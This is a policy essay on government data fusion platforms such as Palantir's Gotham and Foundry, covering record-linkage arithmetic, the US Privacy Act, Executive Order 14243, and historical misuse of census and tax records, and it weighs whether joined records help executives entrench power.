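# Government data fusion platforms and the risk that AI helps executives entrench their power

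## What a data fusion platform is and what it means to entrench power

A data fusion platform is software that links records from separate sources into one searchable model of people, places and events, and gives users tools to act on what they find. Police forces, armies, tax offices and immigration agencies buy these platforms because their records are spread across dozens of systems that weren't designed to work together. The best-known supplier is the American company Palantir Technologies, which sells a platform called Gotham mainly to defence, intelligence and police customers, and another called Foundry to businesses and civilian agencies. Gotham often runs on top of Foundry, so a description of one largely applies to the other.

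The platforms have become a political issue because the people who control them are often people whom elections, courts and legislatures are supposed to restrain. Critics worry that linked records and improving AI could together help a president, a minister or a small group hold on to power despite those checks. Whether they are right depends partly on how the software works, who puts data into it, and under which laws.

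### From separate files to one model

A data fusion platform starts with files, which the customer usually already holds or has obtained from another agency. An older Palantir brochure, which the US government released under the Freedom of Information Act, lists databases, seized media, emails, spreadsheets, web pages and PDFs among the things the software can import. Palantir (2024), a white paper on privacy and governance, describes the company's platforms as tools for managing and using data "rather than collection". Nicole Bennett, an Indiana University researcher who studies federal data, similarly says in Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* that Palantir's Gotham platform takes whatever an agency already has, breaks it into small pieces and connects them.

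What a platform can reveal therefore depends on the data officials choose to put into it. In MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era*, Michael McGrath, who used to run the rival firm i2, gave a sense of how much that could include: a person's tax returns, employment, immigration status and number of children, with AI used to "predict movements and patterns". McGrath was describing what the software can do, and an agency would still have to obtain the tax returns.

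Next, engineers map the files to a shared model, which Palantir calls the ontology. Palantir's *What is the Foundry Ontology?* equates a dataset with a type of object, a row with an object, a column with a property, and a join between tables with a link. For example, a file of driving licences becomes the type "driver", with one object per licence holder. A file from number-plate cameras becomes a set of sightings, and the plate number links each sighting to a car and each car to its owner. An analyst who opens the owner's page sees the sightings without needing to know that two files exist.

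The model includes actions as well as objects. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes "action types", which capture a user's decision or start a process in the customer's existing systems. This matters because it lets officials use the platform to issue instructions as well as look things up.

The platform adds permissions on top of the model. An administrator can attach a security marking to data as small as one table cell, and the marking follows that data into any analysis built from it. Under what Palantir calls purpose-based access control, users apply for access under a stated purpose and see only the data the agency has tied to that purpose. A "checkpoint" can require users to give a reason before they export a file. The audit log records who searched for, viewed or changed what. It is append-only, meaning the software adds entries and never rewrites old ones, and it goes to an archive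 within 24 hours.

These are serious controls, and an agency that turned them all on would know far more about its staff's searches than it could have learned from any paper registry. But the agency decides which ones to turn on. According to Palantir, administrators choose which actions trigger a checkpoint, whether the justification is a paragraph or a ticked box, and which purposes open which data. The white paper is also a vendor's description of available features, so it cannot show which ones any particular agency uses. These controls bind an analyst much more tightly than they bind the head of the agency, who outranks the administrator.

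Users work with tools for search, maps and alerts. ELITE, an app for US immigration officers, is one example. Bennett notes that users can search for people by traits as specific as a tattoo or an immigration status, and that checks which once took weeks now take hours or less. Platforms have since added language models. According to Palantir's platform overview, these models classify documents, translate them and extract names from them, then write "proposals" into the ontology for a human operator to approve. Palantir now also invites customers to build AI agents, which are models that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. It publishes a product guide for AI agents to read, *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, updated in March 2026.

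### Deciding that two records are one person

The platform works only if it can tell that the R. Alvarez in one file is the Rosa Alvarez in another, a task called entity resolution. This is nearly trivial when both files carry the same unique number for her. Without one, the only option is to work with probabilities, as Smith and Elliot point out in *Improving record linkage via Occam's razor*.

The classic method, named after Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, dates from 1969, and governments still use it. Britain's Ministry of Justice runs a tool called Splink on prison, probation and court records. According to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*, the tool treats any two records as belonging to one person if the probability that they match is above a chosen threshold, and that person then receives a new linked identifier. Commercial platforms may use other techniques, but the same arithmetic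 applies to them.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* lists three quantities. The first, λ, is the chance that two records match before anyone has looked at them. For each field, *m* is the probability of what the comparison shows (agreement or disagreement) if the records belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability of the same result if they do not. Treating the fields as independent, the method multiplies:

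odds of a match = λ / (1 − λ) × (*m*₁ / *u*₁) × (*m*₂ / *u*₂) × …

In a hypothetical case, investigators have a record of a suspect and want to find that person in a national file of 300 million people, where the person appears once. They compare the suspect's record with one candidate.

| What the comparison shows | Probability if same person | Probability if different people | Ratio | Chance of a true match so far |
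|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 1 in 300 million |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | about 1 in 316,000 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | about 7% |
| Postcode disagrees | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.2 | about 1.5% |
| First name agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | about 75% |

The figure is only 1.5% because the file is so large. Among 300 million people, about twelve strangers will share the suspect's surname and birth date by chance (300 million × 0.001 × 0.00004). Only one record can be the right one, and the wrong postcode counts against this one. The low figure surprises most people because a shared surname and birth date feel like strong evidence.

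Even at 75%, one such link in four connects the suspect to a stranger. An agency can exclude these errors by raising its threshold from 70% to 99%, but it then loses the true matches too. If the suspect's surname is five times as common as the table assumes, the final figure drops from 75% to about 37%, so a system that applies the average figure to everybody will be overconfident about people with common surnames. The assumption of independence fails for twins, who share a surname, a birth date and often an address.

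Now suppose the two records are compared by Social Security number, the nine-digit number that most Americans keep for life, instead of by first name. Suppose also that the numbers agree in 98% of comparisons between records of the same person and, because of typing errors or fraud, in one of every 100 million comparisons between records of different people. The ratio of those rates is 98 million, which raises the pair's chance of being a match from 1.5% to odds of about 1.5 million to one, even with the wrong postcode. A single shared number therefore lets an agency join whole files in bulk with almost no human checking, and a decision to share that column with another department can matter more than the choice of software.

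### What counts as entrenchment

To entrench power is to make those who hold executive power harder to constrain, remove or replace by lawful means. Paper files can be enough to do this. J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving head of the FBI, kept extensive private files on political figures. The Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) cites a New York Times report of a tape on which President Nixon said he had avoided firing Hoover for fear of reprisal. Hoover was harder to remove even though the president still had the legal power to dismiss him.

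A coup differs from entrenchment because it breaks the rules outright. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that used to need many human supporters. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with a researcher, covers military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and "autocratisation", where elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Entrenchment is closest to autocratisation. It can proceed by steps that are each legally defensible, and it can stop halfway.

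Ordinary law enforcement does not entrench power either. When a platform helps detectives find a murderer, the state gains power over the murderer, but ministers remain as easy to vote out as before. Law enforcement does entrench power when officials choose targets because they threaten the incumbents. The search may look identical on the screen in both cases, which is why much of the later argument concerns who can check the reasons for a search.

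Surveillance is also different from entrenching power. A city that tracks every car may wrong its residents badly without helping the mayor stay in office. Leaking one rival's tax return a week before the vote might help the mayor stay in office, though it involves hardly any surveillance.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, treat authoritarianism more broadly, as a set of practices that can occur under any regime. They compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable such practices to differ significantly between types of regime, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike, in varying mixtures. These features include the pooling of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. This is good reason not to assume that a democratic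 constitution prevents such practices. But the study provides little evidence of how common they are, because the researchers picked systems with enough public documentation to study, and their list of practices includes harms, such as the exclusion of minorities, that need not help anyone stay in office.

A data fusion platform might serve entrenchment by three routes: targeting opponents, shaping who may vote, and controlling officials.

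Targeting opponents means searching joined records for a weakness in a critic, donor, journalist or rival candidate, such as an old tax error, a relative's lapsed visa or a pattern of travel. Few people have a spotless record across all government files, so a government that can search every file at once can nearly always find a lawful pretext to act against someone. It need not use what it finds often, because some people will keep quiet once they believe the search is possible.

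Executives could entrench their power through elections by influencing who stays on the voter roll. Officials compare the roll with other records, such as those in SAVE, the federal database for checking immigration and citizenship status, and then question or remove voters who seem ineligible. The arithmetic above applies here because a false match can attach a stranger's immigration file to a citizen's registration. Honest errors of this kind are not entrenchment, but they would become so if those in power adjusted or tolerated them because of whom they kept from voting.

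Controlling officials is the least obvious way to entrench power. Every government relies on people who can refuse, delay or report an order, and a platform can hold their personnel files, messages and a full record of their searches, called an audit log. An inspector can use the log to catch an officer who looks up a former spouse, but a minister can also use it to learn which analyst has been looking into the minister's friends. Palantir warns that the logs can contain names and email addresses and that only people with the right clearance should see them.

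### The American rules on joining records

The main federal law here is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate. It drew on a 1973 government advisory report, whose code of practice included the idea behind purpose limitation, that data an agency collected for one purpose should not be used for another without new consent or legal authority.

According to APDU, the Act binds federal executive agencies but generally not Congress, the courts, state and local governments (including local police), or White House offices whose only job is to advise the president. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a student on a visa has no rights under it. Many agencies still let everyone see and correct their own records as a matter of policy.

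Nearly all of the Privacy Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", which the U.S. Code defines as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing each system, and an official who wilfully keeps a system without this notice commits a misdemeanour and can be fined up to $5,000.

The definition's weakness is that it depends on how an agency retrieves its records. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), which ACUS's *Privacy Act* summarises, a federal appeals court noted that being able to retrieve records by name is not enough; the agency must actually do so. APDU gives the example of an imaginary woman with an unusual tattoo. If the agency finds her photograph only by searching for the company that did the tattoo, the photograph is not in a system of records, even if her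 name is attached. Platforms that search by attribute come close to falling outside the definition, but the Act would probably still cover most of them because their users also search by name. A federal study commission criticised the definition as early as 1977, according to *The Privacy Act of 1974* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless one of 13 exceptions applies. The most common, "need to know", covers employees of the same agency whose duties require the record. *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) explains that "agency" means the whole cabinet department, that the new use need not fit the purpose for which the record was collected, and that this exception requires neither public notice nor an entry in the disclosure log. Customs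 and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement are both part of the Department of Homeland Security, so they count as one agency under this exception.

A "routine use" is a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose "compatible" with the one for which the agency collected the record. The Act does not define "compatible". To create a routine use, an agency publishes a notice, reports it to Congress and the White House budget office, and waits 30 days for comments, which it must consider but need not answer. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Stuessy 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, quotes the Justice Department's view that this provision is among the Act's most controversial. It lets the executive widen the permitted uses of its own records by publishing a notice, and anyone who objects must persuade a court afterwards that the new use is incompatible.

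The law enforcement exception is stricter. The head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and name the records and the law enforcement activity they are for. As APDU reads it, nobody may use the exception to "generate leads", though that is a large part of why investigators buy these platforms.

One rule bears directly on the targeting of opponents. An agency may not keep records of how anyone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship and protest, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. No agency, including the CIA, can exempt itself from this rule. The protection therefore depends largely on what counts as authorised law enforcement, since a government that opens an investigation into a protest group can at least argue that its files on the protesters are lawful.

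Some comparisons of records also need a matching agreement, a written contract between the agencies that specifies the purpose, the data and when the data will be destroyed. It lasts at most 18 months before renewal, and copies go to Congress. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must normally verify the result and give the person a chance to contest it. But the statute applies these rules only to benefit programmes and to federal personnel and payroll records. They would not seem to cover comparing two databases to find people to deport. They would cover searching payroll files for disloyal civil servants, unless the government did so as a security-clearance check or for counterintelligence, both of which the statute's definition excludes.

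Enforcement of the Act is limited. People can sue, but they can recover damages for a wrongful disclosure only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. Criminal charges are up to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

Two further checks come from outside the Privacy Act. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency must write a privacy impact assessment explaining what personal data a system collects, why, and who will receive it. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget lists merging, centralising or matching databases among the changes that call for an assessment, and this is almost exactly what a fusion platform does. The agency's own chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews the assessment.

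Inspectors general are more independent. Each works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In an example Stuessy gives, the inspector general of the General Services Administration found in March 2023 that the agency had misled other departments about whether Login.gov, its sign-in service for government websites, met federal standards for checking identity. A House subcommittee held a hearing the same month. An inspector general can expose such a failing but cannot order the agency to fix it.

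## The case for joining government records

People who want government records joined argue that keeping them apart also does harm. They point out that agencies held clues that nobody put together before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that federal programmes pay out very large sums in error. They also argue that voters elect a president to run the whole executive branch, and that good software makes abuse easier to catch than it was with paper records.

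### What agencies did not share before 9/11

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, analysed messages linked to three men it knew only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Intelligence officials suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". According to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, a check of the NSA's own database would have shown that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al Hazmi. The State Department could then have found that it had issued US visas to Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar in the same city and on almost the same day. But the NSA waited for other agencies to ask, and none did. Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles on 15 January 2000 and later took part in the hijackings.

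This case is one of the strongest arguments for a data fusion platform. The government already held both sets of records, and an analyst who could search them together might have found the two visas in minutes. But the software would have had little more than a transliterated name to match on, because the records had no number in common.

*How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, criticized the rule that officials must show a "need to know" before they see a record, because it assumes that someone can predict who will need it. The commissioners wanted agencies to feel a duty to share what taxpayers had paid them to collect. Under their plan, each agency would keep its own database, staff at other agencies could search it, and queries would leave an audit trail. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Congress passed a law the same year that created a director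 of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, and required steps towards sharing information about terrorism.

The commissioners drew a more cautious lesson than many who now cite them. They doubted that watchlisting the two men would have prevented the attacks by itself, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country. They also thought "information sharing" described the problem too narrowly, because nobody was in charge of the case. In March 2000 officials in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and the CIA overlooked the cable. A joined database would not have helped there, because the agency already had the information.

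Their proposal was also limited to national security, although they counted customs and immigration records among the useful sources. They asked for guidelines that would "simultaneously empower and constrain officials", and they wrote that their other reforms would not work unless Congress strengthened its oversight. They also warned that the counterterrorism centre they were proposing might put too much power in one place.

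### Money paid in error

The financial argument applies to much more of government. In *Improper Payments* (April 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, estimates that federal improper payments totalled about $186 billion in fiscal year 2025. These are payments that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. Estimates since 2003 add up to about $3 trillion, and the true figure may be much higher because some large programmes report no estimate. One of these is Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which spent about $16.5 billion in 2025.

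| Type of improper payment | What it means | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | The recipient got more than was due | $153.1 billion |
| Unknown | The agency cannot tell whether the payment was right | $14.3 billion |
| Underpayment | The recipient got less than was due | $10.0 billion |
| Technically improper | The recipient was entitled to the money, but the agency broke a rule in paying it | $8.4 billion |

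Linked records can catch some of these errors. The clearest example is a payment to someone who has died, which the Treasury can stop if it has access to the Social Security Administration's list of deaths. GAO urged Congress in 2022 to make a pilot for sharing that list permanent, and a law signed in February 2026 does so from 27 December. GAO also wants a permanent analytics centre to help auditors find fraud across the government. If better matching saved even 1% of the $186 billion, that would be nearly $1.9 billion a year.

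But most of the total is not known to be fraud, and much of it would be out of reach of any database. CMS, the agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that its figures are "not a measure of fraud". It attributes 77% of Medicaid's $37.4 billion in improper payments to insufficient documentation. That is about $28.9 billion, twice the government-wide amount classed as "unknown", so more than half of it must be classed as something else, most likely overpayments. A payment with missing documents may be fraudulent, but it may equally be correct. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* therefore describes the possible savings as only a fraction of the total.

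There is little evidence that joining records has reduced total improper payments. GAO found three programmes whose improper payments fell substantially in 2025. The largest fall, $2.9 billion, was in traditional Medicare, and the health department credited tighter checks before treatment. The agencies running the other two programmes gave no reason. GAO adds that ordinary variation in the estimates could explain part of the declines. The $24 billion rise in the total isn't evidence against joining records either, since it came largely from programmes that had not reported the year before.

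The health department, HHS, has set a target of a 10% increase, by the end of 2026, in Medicare savings from detecting and recovering fraud, waste and abuse. This is only a target, and the department would be measuring its own success. A convincing test would compare similar programmes with and without the extra data, then subtract from any savings the cost of wrongly stopping payments to people who were entitled to them. The death list would be a good place to start, because it is a single file with an obvious use.

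### The order on information silos

President Trump acted on the fraud argument on 20 March 2025, when he signed *Executive Order 14243*. Agency heads must give officials whom they or the president designate "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", along with data and software, so that those officials can look for waste, fraud and abuse. The order expressly covers consolidating records as well as sharing them. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered this, and to send the White House budget office a list of regulations that might need to change.

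Two further instructions cover data outside the agencies' own files. The federal government is to have "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties. The secretary of labor is to have all unemployment records, including those available to the department's inspector general.

The order has limits. It covers only unclassified records, and its main access clause is tied to waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies must also act "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so the Privacy Act still applies. In a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the White House promised that sharing would be "consistent with applicable privacy protections".

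Those limits depend heavily on the executive, though. The regulations under review include the agencies' notices of routine uses, which the agencies can rewrite themselves. The restriction to fraud and waste appears only in the order's general statement of purpose and its clause on federal records, not in its clause on state data. The order does not require a log of the new access, a date for deleting copies or a review by anyone outside the executive. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so anyone whose file an official misuses must rely on the Privacy Act's limited remedies. It also exempts the Executive Office of the President from its definition of an agency, so the White House need not open its own records.

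### What an election entitles a president to do

The democratic argument behind the order is that voters choose a president partly for a programme, and unelected career officials should not be able to stall that programme by withholding their files. The 9/11 Commission gave a practical version of this argument when it wrote that only presidential leadership could produce common standards across the government. Without that leadership, it thought, each agency might only modernise its own closed system.

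Palantir applies similar reasoning to its own role in a letter of 6 March to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had criticised its immigration work (Palantir 2026). The company notes that it has worked for administrations of both parties over two decades. It says it would rather support democratic institutions, however imperfect, than make its support depend on their politics. This argument has some merit, because a supplier that decided which elected governments deserved working software would hold a power that voters had not given it.

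The democratic argument is right that joining records isn't suspect merely because a president wants it. But voters also elect Congress, which wrote the Privacy Act, so a president who bypasses the Act's conditions is overriding one elected branch in the name of another. An electoral mandate can justify using tax and benefit files to recover overpayments, but it can hardly justify searching them for ways to damage candidates in the next election, because the mandate itself comes from voters' freedom to choose someone else.

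### Palantir's defence of its products

Palantir responds to fears of abuse first by saying that its customers control the data. *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a 2020 company blog post that makes this point in privacy law terms: "We act as a data processor, not a data controller".

The company also denies that it is building one giant file on Americans. In its letter, Palantir says that each customer's copy of the software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct", and that departments share data through it only under agreements that comply with the law. It says it has neither proposed a master list of citizens nor been asked for one, and that such a project would threaten its business. Separate copies would make it harder for one official to search everything at once, but they do not rule out transfers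 between copies. Palantir confirms in the letter that immigration officers receive limited data from other departments. EFF replied that Palantir had named no specific legal basis for using Medicaid data in this way.

In Axios' *Palantir CEO rejects surveillance-state fears* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that companies do 98% of the day-to-day monitoring of Americans, often to sell them things like cornflakes, and that people should worry about that rather than government surveillance. Even if the figure is right, a government can arrest people and remove them from the voter roll, while a company selling cornflakes cannot. The risk of entrenched power depends more on what an organization can do with the information than on how much of the monitoring it does.

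The strongest part of Palantir's defence is traceability. An official who photocopies a paper file or emails a spreadsheet home may leave no trace. Palantir says an "indelible audit log" covers every interaction on its platforms from the moment data enters the system. According to its technical guide *Audit logs*, the newer type of log can reach the customer's security team within about 15 minutes. If the agency also limits access by role and purpose, casual snooping becomes much riskier.

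The same guide shows the limits of this protection. Customers are "strongly encouraged" to monitor their own logs, so they may choose not to. Administrators decide who may export the logs and who may read the exported copy. Palantir's published division of security duties also leaves customers to monitor how people use the applications. If J. Edgar Hoover had kept his files on such a platform, the log would have recorded his searches, but it would have belonged to the FBI, which he ran. A log can restrain the head of an agency only if it is read by someone whom that person cannot dismiss or shut out. Whether American auditors and courts have filled that role is a separate question.

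Palantir says that when an agency exports its logs, the export usually leaves out actions taken solely by automated accounts, because those accounts belong to no organisation. The export does include actions by some applications that an agency registers for its own use, and the platform's central archive still holds the entries that the export omits. These omissions could matter more as agencies hand searches to AI agents, depending on the kind of account the agents use.

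A log also does little about surveillance that an agency's leaders have approved, because the searches it records will be authorised. The Intercept (2025) answered Karp's assurances by pointing to classified documents, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, on how Palantir software helped the NSA and its allies spy around the world.

Palantir concedes that there is "always the risk of misuse" and says it builds its software to help investigators find it. But in its letter, the company gives no count of abuses caught, crimes solved or money saved, and supports its claim that customers' systems are separate only with its own description of them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that Palantir cannot leave responsibility to its customers while professing a human rights policy, and wants it to monitor how they use the tools, with independent oversight where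 possible. In *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, New York City's comptroller, Levine, asked the board to commission an outside assessment, as Airbnb and Uber have done, and to publish any findings that would not expose trade secrets.

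## The case that joined records are dangerous whoever holds them

Civil-liberties groups can grant that the present government is honest and that Palantir's controls work as advertised, and still object to joined records. Their objection is mostly about later officials. It has four premises:

- Records outlast the government that gathered them.
- Once an agency has joined its records, each new use costs little.
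- Sooner or later some official will want a use that the public never agreed to.
- People who think the state is watching them withdraw from lawful activity.

If the first three arguments hold, a government that joins its records for honest purposes is building a tool that a dishonest government could use. The last argument concerns a further harm, which begins as soon as the records are joined, even if no one abuses them.

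### The census of 1940

A 1929 law let the Census Bureau use Americans' answers to the 1940 census only for statistics, and never "to the detriment" of the person who gave them. *Discussion*, by the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, recounts that the Justice Department and the military intelligence services drafted an amendment in late 1939 that would have let them read individual answers. J. Edgar Hoover explained that the Census Bureau kept refusing the FBI's requests. The census director, Austin, opposed the amendment, and its sponsors dropped it early in 1940, partly because they feared that fewer people would answer the census.

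Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days, his successor, J.C. Capt, began seeking the access that Austin had resisted. A bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt asked for an executive order, failed to get one, and arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942.

The bureau also supplied tables showing how many people of "Japanese race" lived in each city block, and the authorities used them to force Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast. The tables contained no names. Anderson and Seltzer use the term "meso data" for counts like these, which cover areas so small that officials can use them to find a vulnerable group. Removing names from a file therefore protects people less than it seems to.

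The bureau later gave out names too. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, the two researchers found memos showing that in August 1943 the Treasury secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau delivered them in seven days. This was legal at the time, and Congress did not restore confidentiality until 1947. The memos do not show similar requests about Japanese Americans elsewhere, and the researchers could not tell whether the Secret Service had put anyone on the list under surveillance.

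The case supports a stronger premise than the critics' own, because Franklin Roosevelt was president both when people gave their answers and when Congress withdrew the promise two years later. A war and a new census director were enough to end the promise without a change of government. This was a terrible wrong to a minority, but it is not an example of entrenchment, because it did not obviously make Roosevelt harder to remove.

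### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a single federal data center for research. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, reports that 20 agencies then held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not find out what data existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the White House budget office, concluded that the greatest need was to link the files, so storing them together would not be enough.

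Cornelius Gallagher, the congressman who led the opposition, accepted that nobody was asking for dossiers on citizens, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Linking the files was the difficult part of the plan. Once that was done, answering a question from the police would have been little harder than answering one from an economist. The writer Vance Packard told Gallagher's subcommittee that Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone greedy for power.

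The plan's supporters answered badly. Dunn later called his thin treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight". Budget officials offered to limit the center to samples and statistical summaries. In August 1968 the subcommittee still urged the government to wait until it knew how to protect privacy, and the government never built the center.

The episode therefore cannot show that misuse would have followed. Carl Kaysen, who chaired a government task force on the plan, thought the dangers were so unlikely that the benefits of better economic and social knowledge outweighed them. The plan's defeat also did not keep records apart. As Kraus notes, *Look* magazine pointed out in 1968 that agencies could already match one another's files, which amounted to a data center in practice. In *The Computermen*, the historian Jill Lepore regards the defeat as a missed chance to write rules for personal data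 before the internet took off.

### Officials who wanted the files

By the time Congress passed the Privacy Act six years later, it had better evidence that officials would use records against their critics. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* names two concerns, the illegal surveillance exposed by the Watergate scandal and the government's growing use of computers. EFF adds the White House's lists of enemies and the surveillance of opposition groups. *Privacy under siege* (Pell, 2025) quotes Senator Sam Ervin, the Act's main sponsor, who wanted "limits upon what the Government can know about each of its citizens".

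Some of the worst details came out only after the Act had passed, in a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies led by Frank Church. At a hearing in October 1975, Church said the FBI had "widely misused" tax information to disrupt political activists. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes a secret "Special Service Staff" inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Between 1969 and 1973, this unit targeted more than 10,000 people and groups in what the committee called selective investigations of dissenters. AARC, an online archive of the committee's volumes, puts the list at 8,000 individuals and 3,000 organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the American Library Association. The CIA indexed 300,000 American names in its computers under CHAOS, a programme that tracked people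 protesting against the Vietnam War and racial conditions.

The tax cases matter more than the census for the question of entrenchment. People had filed their returns so that the government could collect revenue, and officials used them against political activists, as we would expect from the argument from later misuse. But the administration failed to keep itself in office. Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, after Congress and the press had investigated and the courts had ruled against him. The episode is therefore evidence that officials will try to use records against their opponents, but much weaker evidence that they can entrench themselves by doing so.

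### Whether people withdraw

Officials expected chilling effects long before anyone measured them. The 1939 census amendment failed partly because of an expected fall in responses, and Church warned that the future of voluntary tax payment was doubtful if the government could use people's tax returns against them.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tested a related idea in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA's monitoring of the internet. Views fell after the leaks. Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is lawful, so if fear caused the fall, it deterred people who had done nothing wrong.

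Fear may not explain the whole fall, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably drawn extra readers to these pages, and their interest could have been fading. Page counts also do not show who stopped reading or why. The study was about internet monitoring, not joined government files. Chilling effects help a government entrench itself only if people give up activities that threaten it, such as protesting, donating or voting, and avoiding a web page is at best indirect evidence of that.

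A database of joined records deters people only if they know or suspect it exists. A rumour of one might deter many people, so a government could benefit from the fear without having working software.

### The argument since 2025

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes three waves of data consolidation over two years. First, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, sought access to the systems of dozens of agencies. Next, other agencies shared their data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The third wave consisted of attempts to use data to purge state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo call the consolidation unlawful, and judges have agreed about parts of it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy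 Breach* (2026) covers a June ruling against pooling citizenship data, and *Fighting DOGE's Data Grab* (Hongo, 2026) reports a win for EFF over federal workers' personnel files.

If that account is right, the uses spread from saving money to deportation to elections in about two years, much faster than Gallagher had feared. But the sequence does not prove that each use made the next possible. An administration that wanted to deport people and check voter rolls might have asked for the data anyway. The sequence is good evidence that officials will want new uses, but weaker evidence that joining the records made those uses easy.

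Pell, writing for the Brookings Institution, is less sure that the law forbids a central database. An agency could announce a new system of records for preventing fraud. Every other agency could then publish a routine use that lets it send in its own files, arguing that preventing fraud is compatible with its original reason for collecting them. Pell thinks the Act's history makes it easy to argue the opposite, but a government that followed each step might defeat the procedural objections that many plaintiffs now raise.

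Pell also recalls Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that followed the September 11 attacks. Its designers wanted to work out which purchases, journeys and other transactions a terrorist plot would require, then search public and private databases for those patterns. Congress ended its funding in 2003 after a public outcry, though some of the research moved to a group working with the NSA. That programme had a specific aim, whereas DOGE's stated aim was to stop waste and fraud in general, and Pell doubts that it achieved much. When DOGE added anti-fraud checks to certain benefit claims made by telephone, the checks flagged two claims out of 110,000 as very likely fraudulent, while retirement claim processing slowed by 25%.

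Pell expects a single database to be "difficult to dismantle" once it exists. It would also attract thieves. A breach at the government's personnel office, disclosed in 2015, affected more than 22 million people. On this argument, joined records are dangerous even if every official is honest, since a foreign intelligence service that copied them could use them to blackmail judges or generals.

Some of the fears remain hypothetical, as Pell acknowledges. One is that officials could combine government files with purchased location data to work out whom a critic meets. Other campaigners go further than the evidence allows. Papers, Please!'s *Palantir breaks new ground in algorithmic surveillance and control* (2025) accuses President Trump of trying to eliminate purpose limitation by redefining it in the order on information silos. But EFF argues that an executive order cannot override a privacy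 law that Congress has passed.

### Is inefficiency a legitimate safeguard?

One objection is that the abuses of the 1940s and 1970s happened with separate files. The FBI got hold of tax information without any fusion platform, and the Census Bureau took only a week to find the names the Treasury wanted. On this view, separation only slows the government down, including honest officials such as the analyst who might have found two hijackers' visas. Ruggles went further in 1967, telling Congress that bringing files together could sometimes improve privacy where there had been flagrant abuses. Palantir now makes a similar argument for its audit logs.

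The reply overlooks the value of separate files in the census case. The Census Bureau and the IRS both kept their own files, yet the bureau repeatedly turned the FBI away before the war, while the FBI did get tax information. A strict law and a stubborn census director, Austin, seem to have made the difference. But Austin's refusal mattered only because the FBI had no copy of its own. If the Justice Department had already held the census answers in a joined system, he would have had nothing to withhold. Keeping files separate gives each keeper a chance to refuse, which is worth having even if the files are easy to search.

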